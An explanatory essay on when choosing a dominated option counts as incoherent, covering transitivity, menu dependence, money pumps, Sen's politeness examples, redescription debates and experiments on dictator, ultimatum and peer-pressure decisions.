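# When rejecting a strictly better option is reasonable rather than incoherent

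## When choosing the worse option is inconsistent

Rational choice theory, a field shared by philosophy and economics, studies which patterns of choice are consistent. One of its simplest expectations is that if someone chooses one thing over another, and the thing she chose then gets better, she should still choose it.

A woman at a canteen picks the soup (A) over the salad (B). At the same price, she would rather have the soup with bread and coffee (A++) than the soup alone. On another day she can have either A++ or the salad, and she takes the salad. Has she made a mistake? The same question arises when researchers test AI systems for consistency. *Incoherent Values?* (Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar, 2026) argues that a language model that prefers A to B should, outside unusual circumstances, also choose A++ over B, and counts a failure to do so as intransitivity.

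### Options, menus and rankings

An option is anything the chooser can take. A menu is the set of options open to her on one occasion, and taking one of them means giving up the rest. She strictly prefers one option to another if she ranks it higher, and she is indifferent if she ranks the two level. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) builds both notions from a single relation, "at least as good as", written ≽:

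- x is strictly preferred to y (x ≻ y) when x ≽ y holds and y ≽ x does not;
- x and y are indifferent (x ~ y) when both hold.

If neither holds, the pair is unranked, which is a different condition from indifference.

Preferences are transitive if, whenever x ≽ y and y ≽ z, also x ≽ z. The canteen customer seems to break this rule with a preference cycle: A++ over A, A over B, and B over A++. One reason to think cycles are irrational is that they leave a person without guidance. If the customer were offered all three lunches at once, she would prefer another lunch to whichever one she was about to take. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Donald Davidson had a more radical reason, which is that transitivity is part of the meaning of "prefers", just as it is part of the meaning of "longer than".

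A sensible-looking rule can still produce cyclic preferences. Bossert and Suzumura (2009), in *Consistency, Choice and Rationality*, retell Howard Raiffa's story of a Mr Jones comparing three properties. Suppose he compares them two at a time on cost, space and location, and prefers the one that ranks better on more of these criteria. With the ranks below (1 is best), his preferences form a cycle.

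| Property | Cost | Space | Location |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Q | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| R | 3 | 1 | 2 |

P beats Q on cost and space, Q beats R on cost and location, and R beats P on space and location. But Jones's vote-counting rule could never produce the canteen pattern. If A beats B on two of the three criteria, and A++ is at least as good as A on every criterion, then A++ also beats B on those two criteria.

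### Three senses of "better"

An option can be better in one respect, as a larger flat is better for space even if the rent is too high. It can be better in every listed respect, meaning better in at least one and worse in none. Or it can be better all things considered, once the chooser has weighed everything she cares about. A++ is better than A in every listed respect, because it is the canteen's same soup at the same price with two extras. The plain soup is therefore a dominated option, meaning that it is no better than an available alternative in any listed respect and worse in at least one.

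If a list of the respects that matter is complete, and some favour A++ while none favour A, then A++ is better overall. But the person who writes the list is usually not the chooser, and may leave out something that matters to her. For example, a customer who cannot eat wheat gains nothing from bread served with her soup, and she is worse off if the cook has already put it in.

Economists often assume that people always prefer a larger bundle of goods to a smaller one, and call such preferences monotone. An older version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry treats this as an additional property that preferences may have, and transitivity does not imply it. Collins, in *Rationality*, points out that a person could prefer less money to more, or prefer sums divisible by seven, and still satisfy the basic axioms. So whether the customer prefers A++ to A depends on her, and we can't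 infer it just from the number of extras.

### When the three choices conflict

Choosing B over A++ clearly contradicts the customer's other preferences only if she prefers A++ to A all things considered, strictly prefers A to B, and has the same options each time.

A single lunch does not establish that she strictly prefers the soup to the salad, since she may have been indifferent and taken the soup because it was nearer. There would still be a conflict under full transitivity, because A++ ≻ A and A ~ B together imply A++ ≻ B. But that inference relies on the least secure part of transitivity. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a row of 1,000 cups of coffee, each with one more grain of sugar than the last. Nobody can taste the difference between neighbouring cups, so a drinker may be indifferent between each cup and the next, yet she clearly prefers one end of the row to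 the other.

The same thing can happen at lunch. Suppose the customer's enjoyment is measured on a scale, and she notices only differences greater than 1. Let A be at 0, B at 0.8 and A++ at 1.5. She notices that A++ is better than A, but notices no difference between A and B or between B and A++, so she can take the salad without going against any of her preferences. This would not be possible if she strictly preferred A to B, because two noticeable gaps in the same direction add up to a noticeable gap. If A and B are unranked, there is no preference between them for transitivity to combine with her preference for A++ over A, so the conflict does not arise.

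The options must also stay the same for two choices to be inconsistent. Bhattacharyya, Pattanaik and Xu (2009), in *Choice, internal consistency, and rationality*, mention a consumer who chooses cold salad over hot soup in very warm weather and the soup when it is cold. If the canteen customer turned down the soup in a heatwave, her options were soup on a hot day and salad on a hot day, so her earlier choice in January is no evidence that she is inconsistent.

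Redescription of this kind would excuse any choice if it had no limit, because any two choices differ in something, if only the date. *Money-Pump Arguments* (Gustafsson 2022) proposes treating two outcomes as different only if it can be rational to care about the difference. Heat passes this test, but the date by itself presumably doesn't. With this limit, consistency is no longer a purely formal matter, because somebody has to judge what a reasonable person may care about.

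### Consistency across menus

The customer's three choices were each from a menu of two. Contraction consistency applies to choices from menus of different sizes. An option chosen from a menu should still be chosen when other options are removed. If she picks the soup from a menu of soup, salad and omelette, she should still pick it after the omelette sells out.

Now put A++, A and B on one menu and let her choose.

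- If she takes A++, she breaks the rule, because from A++ and B alone she takes B.
- If she takes A, she breaks it, because from A++ and A alone she takes A++.
- If she takes B, she breaks it, because from A and B alone she takes A.

There is no fourth lunch to retreat to. With a cycle among the pairs, every choice from the full menu violates contraction consistency.

The weak axiom of revealed preference is a stronger condition than contraction consistency. If a person chooses x over y from one menu, she must not choose y from any other menu that contains x. Suppose the customer chooses soup from a menu of soup, salad and omelette, but salad from a menu of soup, salad and pie. Neither menu contains the other, so contraction consistency does not apply to them directly, but her choices violate the weak axiom.

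Her original three lunches do not break the weak axiom, because no two of those menus share a pair of options. Detecting a cycle spread over separate pairs requires a condition on chains of choices. According to Bossert and Suzumura, Paul Samuelson, the economist who introduced the weak axiom in 1938, saw this gap himself, and Hendrik Houthakker closed it in 1950 with an axiom covering chains of any length. Bhattacharyya and colleagues note that, for choices in general, a chain condition called the congruence axiom holds exactly when a single ranking of all the options could account for everything the person chose. Not everyone accepts such rules as tests of rationality. In *Internal Consistency of Choice*, Sen (1993) argues that judging consistency requires looking beyond choice to aims, values or norms.

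### The money pump

The best-known argument against cycles is that they cost money. Suppose the canteen sells lunch vouchers and the customer has settled preferences, A++ ≻ A ≻ B ≻ A++. She holds a voucher for A++ and has 20 in cash. A trader offers to swap it for a B voucher at no charge, and she accepts because she prefers B. He then offers her A for her B at a price of 1, and she pays. Finally, he offers her A++ for her A, also for 1, and she pays. She now holds the voucher she started with but has only 18 in cash, and ten such rounds would take all her money.

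The idea goes back to Frank Ramsey in the 1920s. It needs two assumptions, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy spells out: the options can be combined with money, and she would pay some sum, however small, for each swap she prefers. In Gustafsson's example, a dean charges a new professor $20 for each of three contract changes, and the professor ends up with his original offer, $60 poorer.

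An obvious reply is that the customer could foresee the later offers. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz (2020), in *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight*, grant that foresight defeats the standard money pump. If she knows all three offers in advance, she can reason backward from the last one, where she would pay to turn A into A++. Accepting the middle offer would therefore leave her with A++ minus the payments. She prefers B to that, so she would refuse. The opening offer is then a choice between B and A++. She takes B and stops, having paid nothing.

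Gustafsson and Rabinowicz answer with a different sequence, the Upfront Money Pump. She again starts with A++. The trader first offers to go away if she pays him 1. If she refuses, he offers A for her A++, and if she refuses again, he offers B for her A++. Accepting any offer ends the dealings. Working backwards, she would accept B at the last offer, since she prefers it to A++. At the middle offer she therefore chooses between A now and B later, and she would take A. At the opening offer she chooses between A++ less 1 and A. As long as the extras are worth more than 1 to her, her foresight leads her to pay 1 to keep what she already had.

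She might refuse to trade, but if she would never pay anything to get A++ instead of A, it is hard to say in what sense she prefers it. A more serious suggestion is that she resolve at the start to turn down every offer, and keep to that. Gustafsson replies that when the last offer comes she still prefers B to A++, so keeping the resolution means choosing against her preference. If the resolution has changed what she prefers, she has escaped exploitation by giving up her cyclic preferences, which is what the argument was meant to show she should do. And if she keeps to the plan because she hates being exploited, he thinks she is giving weight to a sunk cost, since at that stage all that matters is what she can still get.

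Defenders of resolute planning should object to that last principle, because they think that having made a plan is itself a reason to carry it out. Gustafsson denies that a bare past decision gives any such reason, but this is unlikely to persuade them. The objection that traders like this hardly exist is weaker. The pump is meant to expose a fault in the preferences, and whether a person is rational should not depend on whom she meets. But every version does require the preferences to stay the same during the trading. If a customer wanted soup on Monday and salad on Tuesday, her change of preference does not give a trader a cycle to exploit.

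### Reading preferences off choices

So far the customer's preferences have been given, but an observer at the canteen sees only what is on her tray. Economists have long tried to work from choices alone, partly because they had no accurate way to measure the pleasure that people get from goods. Samuelson wanted to drop utility altogether. A shopper who buys one bundle of goods when she could have afforded another reveals the first to be better, and she violates his weak axiom if she ever reveals the reverse. As Bossert and Suzumura explain, he derived almost all the standard results about consumer demand from that one condition. Another advantage is that a finite record of prices and purchases can refute it.

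Reading preferences this way assumes that the customer noticed the option she passed over and sees the options as the observer describes them. It also depends on her beliefs. If she took the salad because she thought the bread was stale, we learn her opinion of the bread but very little about how she ranks fresh bread and coffee. This is one reason why mentalists, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls them, insist that preferences are states of mind that combine with beliefs to produce choices. Behaviourists treat preferences as no more than a summary of the choices.

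Slips are a further problem, and the money pump can help measure how serious a violation is. Echenique, Lee and Shum (2011), in *The Money Pump as a Measure of Revealed Preference Violations*, used panel data on households' food spending to calculate how much money one could extract from each consumer who broke the axioms of revealed preference. They found many violations, but most of the sums were small, and once they allowed for errors in the data, they could not reject the hypothesis that the consumers were rational.

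Nor do choices that vary from day to day prove a cycle. *Transitivity of preferences*, a review of Amos Tversky's classic 1969 experiment and more than 20 other studies of people and animals, concludes that unambiguous evidence of intransitive individuals is lacking. One difficulty is that a person's most frequent choices can form a cycle even if her ranking is transitive every day. Suppose the customer ranks the lunches A++, A, B on a third of days; A, B, A++ on another third; and B, A++, A on the rest. Over many days, she takes A++ over A two times out of three, and does the same with A over B and B over A++. This explanation works only if she sometimes prefers the plain soup to the soup with bread and coffee. If she prefers A++ to A every day, then on any day that she prefers A to B, she also prefers A++ to B, so she cannot choose the salad over A++ more often than she chooses it over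 A.

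## Leaving the largest slice: choices that depend on the menu

The canteen customer was choosing only for herself. When people share a table, they often leave the food they would most like to eat, and this can break the rules of consistent choice without making them seem confused. The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen used such cases to argue against the idea that choices can be consistent or inconsistent in themselves.

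### The last apple and the cake

A dinner guest can take the last apple in the basket or go without. She would like the apple but goes without, because taking the last one would be rude. If the basket had held two apples, she would have taken one. Bossert and Suzumura (2008), in *External Norms and Rationality of Choice*, write Sen's example as choices from two menus:

- from {nothing, apple 1} she chooses nothing;
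- from {nothing, apple 1, apple 2} she chooses apple 1.

Contraction consistency requires her to keep choosing apple 1 when apple 2 is removed, but she doesn't. She also violates the weak axiom of revealed preference, because she chooses apple 1 over taking nothing from one menu and taking nothing over apple 1 from the other. Both violations occur whether she wants to leave the apple for someone else or is protecting her reputation.

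Sen's other well-known guest likes cake but never takes the largest slice, so she takes the second largest. Let A be a small slice, A+ a medium one and A++ a large one.

| Slices on the plate | She takes |
|---|---|
| A, A+ | A |
| A+, A++ | A+ |
| A, A++ | A |
| A, A+, A++ | A+ |

She chooses A+ from the plate of three, but if someone removes A++ she switches to A, which violates contraction consistency. Baccelli (2013), in *Le comportement et le concept de choix*, points out that the violation recurs as larger slices are added, because each one moves her choice up by one. But her choices from pairs contain no cycle, since she takes A over A+, A+ over A++, and A over A++. An observer who only ever offered her two slices would conclude that she was consistent, but would also wrongly conclude that she liked small slices.

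Manners can also produce a cycle. *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory* (Mamou 2018) gives an example in which a friend offers you two pieces of fruit and will eat the one you leave. You take a big apple (A++) over an orange (B), and an orange over a small apple (A), but when offered the two apples, you politely take the small one. This cycle runs in the opposite direction to the canteen customer's, but it also violates transitivity.

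Menu dependence can come from a concern for fairness as well as from etiquette. Bhattacharyya and colleagues discuss an example that R. Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa devised in 1957, in which an arbitrator considers how far each party falls short of the best result it could have had. Suppose he picks a settlement that somewhat disappoints both parties, and then the settlements that one party would have liked best become unavailable. The original settlement is still possible, but it now gives that party the most it can get, while the other party is still disappointed. To share the disappointment, the arbitrator moves to a different settlement, and so violates contraction consistency.

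### Taking something and ending up with it

Sen concluded that the idea of purely internal consistency is "essentially confused". Leaving an apple on Monday and taking one on Tuesday don't contradict each other by themselves, as two statements can. They conflict if we read Monday's act as "taking nothing is better than taking an apple" and Tuesday's as the reverse. To know whether that reading is right, we have to know what the guest was trying to do. In *Is the idea of purely internal consistency of choice bizarre?*, Sen (2012) argues that it is. He also wanted to find out how much of economic theory could do without conditions of internal consistency. His 1993 article extends Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem, a result about combining individual preferences into a social choice, without requiring the social choices to be internally consistent.

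In *Maximization and the Act of Choice* (1997), Sen describes a guest at a garden party who spots the most comfortable chair. She would be delighted if the host put her in it, but she will not rush to take it herself. She ends up in the good chair either way, so what Sen calls the "culmination outcome" is the same. The "comprehensive outcome" includes how she got there, and a guest who cares about that can prefer being given the chair to taking it.

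The same distinction can explain an apparent refusal of A++. Suppose a guest helping herself would take a small slice of cake (A) over a biscuit (B). She would rather be served a large slice (A++) than a small one, but she would feel greedy taking a large slice herself, so when the plate holds only A++ and B, she takes the biscuit. An observer would see a cycle (A++ over A, A over B, B over A++) only by combining her preference about what she is served with her choices about what to take. If she would also take the small slice over the large one when helping herself, all her choices fit one ranking of acts: taking A, then taking B, then taking A++.

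### Putting the manners into the description

A defender of the axioms can reply that Sen has described the options badly. Taking the medium slice is rude when it is the largest on the plate, as it is with two slices, but polite when a third, larger slice is there. If the guest cares about this, taking the slice rudely and taking it politely are different options, and she has not reversed her choice between the same two things.

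The defender can describe a slice as "the largest slice on the plate" without building the guest's manners into the description. A rude guest can see this fact as well as a polite one, and nobody could follow the polite guest's rule without it. If she knew only that a slice weighed 150 grams, she could not tell whether she should leave it. The reply therefore needs no moral language in its descriptions of the options, only the facts that the chooser uses.

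The new description still allows a test of contraction consistency. Baccelli labels the slices by their rank in size, so that every plate has a largest slice, a second largest, and so on. The guest takes the second largest whether there are two slices or ten, as the axiom requires. If she took the second largest of three slices but the largest of two, she would violate the axiom even under the new labels. The test covers fewer menus than before, though, because no plate can hold a second-largest and a third-largest slice without a largest one.

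He treats the apple in a similar way, since apple 1 is the only apple on one menu and one of two on the other. But the full description may need more than the number of apples. If the host has already had some fruit, the guest can take the last apple without being rude. Offered the same basket, she will leave the apple before the host has eaten and take it afterward. Her choice from {nothing, apple 1} is therefore not determined until we specify whether the host has eaten.

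Another of Sen's examples is harder to redescribe. A man fasts when he could eat well, but if only a little food is available he eats it, because going without would no longer be much of a fast. Baccelli suggests this man cares about which menu he has. If he could choose between menus, he would choose the one with plenty of food, so that he could refuse it, and his choices between menus would satisfy contraction consistency. That seems right about his motive, but it tests his consistency with a choice between menus, which he may never face.

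### How far redescription can go

Bhattacharyya and colleagues give redescription a general form. For each option, the theorist decides which changes of menu make choosing it a different act. Taking an apple from a basket of two might count as the same act as taking one from a basket of three, while taking the only apple counts as a different act. These acts become the new options. Redescribing options this way can remove violations of the axioms, but Bhattacharyya and colleagues prove that it never creates one. The result is the ordinary theory if no change of menu makes a difference. If every change does, no option appears on two menus, so nobody can violate the axioms.

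Filipović (2024), in *Normative Decision Theory and Reindividuation of the Outcomes*, shows how easily this can excuse a bad set of preferences. Herb buys shares only for the return, but odd feelings about particular pairings lead him to prefer Fiat to Renault, Renault to Volkswagen and Volkswagen to Fiat. The cycle disappears if we split Fiat into "Fiat when the alternative is Renault", which he ranks first, and "Fiat when the alternative is Volkswagen", which he ranks last. The same method removes any cycle, including the canteen customer's.

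This is a serious problem for anyone who agrees with David Hume that no preference is irrational on its own and thinks rationality requires only consistency. If every set of preferences can be made to look consistent, then on their view rationality requires nothing. The philosopher John Broome used this argument against such views in *Weighing Goods* (1991), with the example of Maurice, who prefers staying at home to visiting Rome, visiting Rome to mountaineering, and mountaineering to staying at home. Cities bore Maurice and mountains frighten him, but he thinks it would be cowardly to stay at home when he could go mountaineering. Separating "home" from "home, and a coward" removes his cycle just as splitting Fiat removes Herb's, even though Maurice's explanation makes some sense and Herb's doesn't.

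Broome's solution is much like Gustafsson's limit on redescription. It counts outcomes as different only if it is rational to prefer one to the other. The cake guest passes this test, since a reasonable person can care about whether she is being rude to the other diners. Herb fails it if the return is all he wants, because the return on Fiat shares does not depend on what else he could have bought. Broome also offers a largely equivalent version, in which people may distinguish outcomes as finely as they like, but rationality requires them to be indifferent between outcomes that do not differ in any way that matters.

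Filipović argues that nobody can say in general which differences justify a preference. Suppose Maurice's reason is that he would feel silly staying at home to watch a documentary about mountains after refusing to go to them. If that feeling counts, why don't Herb's feelings about Volkswagen? If it doesn't, why should Maurice give up the option he values more just to satisfy a rule? Unclear cases like Maurice's do not make Broome's rule empty, as long as there are clear cases on both sides. It is harder to explain why Maurice should care about the rule. Broome can answer that the feeling does not change how good staying at home is, but Maurice can dispute that claim about what is good without being inconsistent.

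James Dreier tried to avoid such claims by asking about preferences that people cannot act on. Maurice prefers home without the cowardice to Rome, and Rome to mountaineering, so he should also prefer home without the cowardice to mountaineering. He can never face that choice, because turning down the mountains makes staying at home cowardly. But he can imagine it, and if he still wouldn't prefer home, his preferences are intransitive. The corresponding question about the cake guest can be tested in practice, since the host can serve her the large slice and see whether she is pleased.

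But Herb can pass this test. Filipović points out that Herb may well say he prefers "Fiat when the alternative is Renault" to Volkswagen, and his preferences will seem just as circular as before. Mamou objects that people with good reasons can also fail the test. He imagines a woman who has the same cycle as Maurice but for a different reason. Going to Rome when she could have stayed at home makes her homesick. She has no reason to give the answer about home that Dreier's test requires of Maurice. Dreier could ask her about Rome instead, but he would have to know her reason first.

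Mamou thinks decision theory doesn't need to regulate descriptions, because it assumes from the start that the description includes everything the chooser cares about. Maurice can describe his options with the cowardice or without it, but he can't claim that both descriptions are complete. This stops people from switching descriptions when caught in a cycle, but it doesn't stop Herb, who can say from the beginning that the pairings matter to him. Filipović would rather give up redescription and accept that transitivity is a requirement only in some areas of life. Someone would then have to say which areas, and that seems hard to do without the same judgements about good and bad reasons that Broome's rule needs.

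Broome's rule seems the best of these proposals because it distinguishes the cake guest from Herb. But anyone who uses it to defend the axioms against Sen has already accepted much of his argument.

### Consistency once the norm is stated

In his 1997 paper, Sen suggested that a person may first restrict herself to the permissible options on a menu and then look for the best of them. Bossert and Suzumura develop a similar idea into a formal theory. They keep the original options and represent a norm as a list of prohibitions, each pairing a menu with an option that nobody should take from it. For the apple, the only prohibition is on taking apple 1 from {nothing, apple 1}. The norm must leave at least one permitted option on every menu. Given the norm, a person's choices are consistent if she always takes the best permitted option according to a single ranking.

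If a guest takes x when y is available, we can infer that she ranks x at least as high as y, but only if the norm allowed her to take y. So when she leaves the last apple, we learn nothing about how she ranks apples. When she takes one of two, we learn that she ranks an apple at least as high as nothing. Both choices are consistent with a ranking that puts apples at the top.

The rebuilt consistency condition applies to any permitted option x on a menu. If her other choices reveal, directly or through a chain of comparisons, that x is at least as good as every permitted option there, then she must be willing to take x from that menu. Bossert and Suzumura prove that her choices satisfy this condition exactly when a complete and transitive ranking can account for them, given the norm. If nothing is prohibited, the condition is the ordinary one.

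The cake guest could still choose incoherently. Suppose her norm is never to take the largest slice when there are others, and she takes A+ from a plate of A, A+ and A++. If we replace A++ with a slice twice its size, the norm still permits only A and A+, so she should take A+ again. If she takes A instead, her choice implies that she ranks A at least as high as A+, and she should have been willing to take A from the first plate. If she was not, no ranking combined with this norm can explain both choices.

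She could also fail by taking the largest slice, because the theory assumes that people never break the norm. Bhattacharyya and colleagues think this assumption is far too strict. Someone who adores mangoes and has not eaten one for five years might take the last mango at a party, although he would never take the last pear. He cares about manners, but also about other things. Their own framework allows for his choice, because it treats taking the last mango as a distinct option that he can weigh against the others. It also fits Luce and Raiffa's arbitrator better, because he balances two disappointments and does not regard any settlement as forbidden.

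The norm also has to be the right one. Nick Baigent and Wulf Gaertner had earlier proposed a theory in which a person takes her second-favourite option whenever she has a single favourite, and may take any of her favourites when several tie. Bossert and Suzumura object that this gives the wrong answer for a basket with one apple and one orange. Politeness does not require a guest who prefers apples to leave the apple, since everyone else may prefer oranges. With cake, though, the guest can reasonably assume that the others would also like the largest slice.

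A larger difficulty is that the theory puts almost no limit on what a norm can forbid. Suppose an observer waits until Herb has made his three choices, then writes a norm forbidding whatever he turned down. Herb took the only permitted option on each menu, so he counts as consistent. Bossert and Suzumura say that they do not endorse arbitrary norms, but their theorems do not exclude this one. The emptiness problem therefore now lies in the list of prohibitions rather than the description of the options. To avoid it, the observer needs evidence for the norm besides the choices it is supposed to excuse. Politeness about cake easily meets this requirement, because the guest can state her rule in advance and most people already know it.

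### The same choices with different reasons

Baccelli separates Sen's claim that every formal condition of consistency has reasonable exceptions from his claim that such a condition applies to a person only given some assumptions about her preferences. Baccelli doubts that the examples establish the first claim. For each example, including one in which the menu gives the chooser new information, he finds a way of understanding the choice that satisfies contraction consistency. He suggests that a consistent person's choices may always satisfy this condition at some level of description, even if we can't know beforehand which level.

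He thinks the claim about preferences is stronger than Sen made it. The polite guest could have a twin who makes the same choices and has the same beliefs but doesn't care about manners. The twin also goes without when there is one apple and takes an apple when there are two, although the number of apples means nothing to her. Only the guest is consistent, but no one could tell the two apart from a record of their choices. The guest is consistent because, given what she cares about, she sees the only apple and one of two apples as different options. Her preferences therefore help to determine what her options are, as well as how she ranks them.

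Bossert and Suzumura hope that their theory allows Sen's criticism and the traditional approach to coexist. Bhattacharyya and colleagues reply that the theory supports Sen, because nobody can write down the norm without knowing what the chooser cares about. They seem to be right, so an observer who finds a violation has evidence that her description of the options omits something that matters to the chooser, that the chooser is inconsistent, or both. She can't tell which from the violation alone. Bhattacharyya and colleagues warn her against either declaring the chooser irrational or assuming that there must be a hidden reason.

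The observer can look for more evidence, though. If the guest says she leaves the largest slice for the other diners, the observer can check whether she still leaves it when nobody else wants cake. If she does, consideration for the others is not the whole explanation.

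## Taking nine dollars instead of ten: refusals that send a signal

The guest who leaves the largest slice knows the other diners can see her plate. In experiments, people also give up money because of what a stranger might think of them, even when the stranger will never learn who they are. Some pay to keep the stranger from finding out there was any money to share.

### Paying a dollar to leave quietly

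In the dictator game, one person (the dictator) receives a sum of money and divides it however she likes with an anonymous receiver, who must accept the division. *What you don't know won't hurt me* (Dana, Cain and Dawes, 2006) added a second decision. Forty dictators at Carnegie Mellon University first chose how to divide $10 with another participant in the room. Then, before the receivers had heard about the game, the experimenters offered each dictator $9 instead. If she took it, the receiver would get nothing and would never learn of the game. If she declined, the experimenters would carry out her division and show the receiver the instructions. Taking the $9 did not let her leave the room any sooner.

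Eleven of the 40 dictators took the $9. Let A be $9 for the dictator and nothing for the receiver, and let A++ be $10 to divide. In money terms A is dominated, because a selfish dictator could have kept all $10, and one who cared about the receiver could have kept $9 and given her the other dollar. Nine of the eleven had just decided to give the receiver something, then left her with nothing.

Dana and colleagues thought that these dictators left to avoid falling short of what the receiver would expect. But a dictator might also leave to escape responsibility, because she prefers not to have to choose, or because she assumes that an experimenter who offers an exit wants people to use it. A second study tested these explanations with 45 new dictators, 21 in the original game and 24 in a private version. In the private version, the receiver would not learn of the game whatever the dictator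 did, and any gift reached her as an "additional payment" with a note thanking her for her time.

Nine of 21 dictators left the original game, but only one of 24 left the private one. The three rival explanations apply equally to both versions, so they can't explain the difference. A wish to think well of oneself doesn't explain it either, since dictators know what they have done in both versions. Across the two studies, 20 of 61 dictators left the original game, including 17 of the 43 who had planned to give something.

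Dana and colleagues suggest a simple formula for the dictator's utility:

U = X − m − α|μ − m|

Here X is the sum she has to divide, m is her gift, μ is the gift she thinks the receiver expects, and α measures how much she minds the gap between the two. Suppose she thinks the receiver expects $5, and α is 0.5. Keeping everything is worth 10 − 2.5 = 7.5 to her, and giving $5 is worth 5. Leaving is worth 9, because a receiver who doesn't know about the money won't expect a gift. Anyone who thinks the receiver expects $5 and whose α is above 0.2 should leave.

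This formula cannot fully explain the dictators' choices. It includes no concern for the receiver's welfare, so it implies that anyone who would give away more than a dollar will take the exit, yet 26 of the 43 who planned to give something stayed. And in the private game, 13 of the 24 dictators gave money to someone who expected none.

Later experiments also found people willing to pay to avoid sharing. Broberg, Ellingsen and Johannesson (2007), in *Is generosity involuntary?*, estimated the lowest payment each person would accept to leave a dictator game. The average was 82% of the sum to be divided. A selfish person should hold out for the full sum, and so should someone who also cares about the receiver. Only 36% of participants named a price consistent with selfish or social preferences. Lazear, Malmendier and Weber (2012), in *Sorting in Experiments with Application to Social Preferences*,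 found that many people who share would rather avoid the game, and that some will pay to do so.

Dana and colleagues compare this with a telephone experiment Samuel Gaertner published in 1973. A caller whose voice suggested that he was African American rang white liberals and conservatives, said he had used his last dime on a wrong number, and asked them to call a tow truck for him. Liberals were more likely than conservatives to help once he had asked, but also more likely to hang up before he could ask.

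### When a refusal carries information

People take the $9 exit because the receiver learns nothing from it, but other refusals are worthwhile only because somebody notices them. A costly signal is an act that lets observers infer a hidden trait, because the act is worthwhile only for people who have that trait.

Suppose a school lets each pupil take one free item: a practice book for the college entrance test (A), the same book with an online course (A++), or a cinema ticket (B). Some pupils intend to stay in town after school, and others intend to leave for college. Their classmates cannot observe these intentions but prefer people who will stay. They ignore the book but assume that anyone who takes the course is leaving. Losing their approval lowers either kind of pupil's payoff by 50.

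| Value to a pupil who is | A | A++ in private | A++ in public | B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| staying | 15 | 40 | −10 | 10 |
| leaving | 30 | 110 | 60 | 10 |

If the choice is between the course and the cinema ticket, the staying pupil loses 30 (40 − 10) by refusing the course, and the leaving pupil loses 100 (110 − 10). Approval is worth 50 to each, so refusing is the best choice only for the staying pupil. The classmates' assumption is therefore correct, which gives them a reason to keep making it.

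Refusing distinguishes the two pupils only if approval is worth more than 30 and less than 100. If it were worth 20, both would take the course, and if it were worth 120, both would refuse. Refusing can also distinguish pupils who lose the same amount by it but value approval differently. Suppose both pupils would lose 30 by refusing, but the leaving pupil valued her classmates' approval at only 10 because she would soon lose touch with them. Again, only the staying pupil would refuse.

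In public, the staying pupil ranks the book first, the ticket second and the course last. As with the guest who would like to be served a large slice but won't take one, her preferences form a cycle only if we combine this ranking with her private preference for the course over the book.

Bursztyn and Jensen (2015), in *How Does Peer Pressure Affect Educational Investments?*, ran an experiment much like this one. They offered eleventh-grade students in four low-income Los Angeles high schools free access to an online course for the SAT, a college entrance test. Two versions of the sign-up form differed by a single word: the decision would be kept private from everyone, either "including" or "except" the other students in the room. In ordinary classes, sign-up was 11 percentage points lower when classmates would find out. In the more advanced honours classes, the wording made no difference.

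The two kinds of class contain different students, so Bursztyn and Jensen also looked at students who took some classes of each kind. The timetable determined which kind they were in when the researchers arrived. Making the decision public lowered sign-up by 15 percentage points among those in an ordinary class, where few others signed up, and raised it by 8 points among those in an honours class, where many did. The two groups were similar students offered the same course, but they had different audiences.

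They found a similar pattern among students using remedial English and maths software, after its makers began publishing the names of the top three scorers. Performance fell by 24% overall and by 40% among the students who had been doing best, mainly because they attempted fewer questions.

Bursztyn and Jensen connect these results to models in which students trade off loyalty to a group against economic success, as in the example above. Their data fit such models but are also consistent with plain conformity. A student who expects teasing has a reason to refuse the course even if her classmates infer nothing about her plans.

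### Turning down an unfair split

In the ultimatum game, a proposer offers a responder part of a sum of money. If she accepts, they divide it as he proposed, and if she refuses, neither gets anything. A responder who refuses 2 out of 10 therefore gets nothing instead of 2. *Social preferences trump emotions in human responses to unfair offers* (Buskens, Kovacic and colleagues, 2023) reports that in many experiments, around half of responders refuse offers of less than 30% of the total.

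Someone who refuses a proposer's offer might be signaling that she won't accept bad treatment. She might also refuse out of fairness, since refusing punishes the proposer and leaves them equal, or out of anger, or because she doesn't want to see herself as someone who puts up with such offers. Experimenters try to separate these motives by changing who loses from a refusal and who finds out about it.

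Abbink, Sadrieh and Zamir (2002), in *Fairness, Public Good, and Emotional Aspects of Punishment Behavior*, varied only what proposers learned about refusals. Proposers chose between a 5–5 and an 8–2 split in each of eight rounds, with a new partner every time. In half the sessions, they saw each refusal immediately. In the others, they learned only their total earnings at the end. If responders cared only about a fair outcome, they should have refused equally often in both. They refused more often when the proposer could see, but the evidence for this difference is weak (p = 0.09, one-tailed, with six sessions of each kind).

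The gap had almost closed by the last two rounds, which fits what Abbink and colleagues think was happening: responders were building a reputation for toughness as a group, so that proposers would make better offers to whoever met them next. They would lose this motive as the game ran out, whereas someone who simply enjoyed being seen to punish would enjoy it just as much in round eight. Proposers who could see the response switched to an equal offer 44% of the time after a refusal, compared with 11% after an acceptance.

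Other experiments use the impunity game, in which a responder who refuses loses her own share while the proposer keeps his. Refusing makes the outcome less equal and punishes nobody, so a preference for fair outcomes cannot explain it. Yet *The private rejection of unfair offers and emotional commitment* (Yamagishi et al., 2009) found that 30–40% of responders refused unfair offers in this game, compared with 60–70% in the ordinary ultimatum game. The rate was similar when the proposer would not find out about the refusal. Yamagishi and colleagues argue that anger or disgust commits people to behave consistently whatever the immediate consequences, which over time gives them a reputation for consistency.

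Ma, Li and colleagues (2012), in *Rejection of Unfair Offers Can Be Driven by Negative Emotions*, noticed that Yamagishi's participants might have thought the experimenters knew who had refused. They therefore had students in Hefei, China, draw an envelope containing an offer and real banknotes, decide in a cubicle whether to take the money, and drop the sealed envelope into a ballot box. An experimenter watched some students in the cubicle, while others were alone. The researchers told the students that the offers came from real people, but they had invented the proposers.

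Buskens and colleagues used real proposers, who did not know whether a refusal would lose them points. Unfair offers were therefore equally common in the two games, and responders had no reason to expect worse offers in one than in the other. After all 48 games, proposers learned only their total points.

| Experiment | Who loses from a refusal | Who learns of it at the time | 8–2 offers refused |
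|---|---|---|---|
| Abbink and colleagues | both players | proposer | 40.6% |
| Abbink and colleagues | both players | not the proposer | 22.5% |
| Buskens and colleagues | both players | not the proposer | 33.3% |
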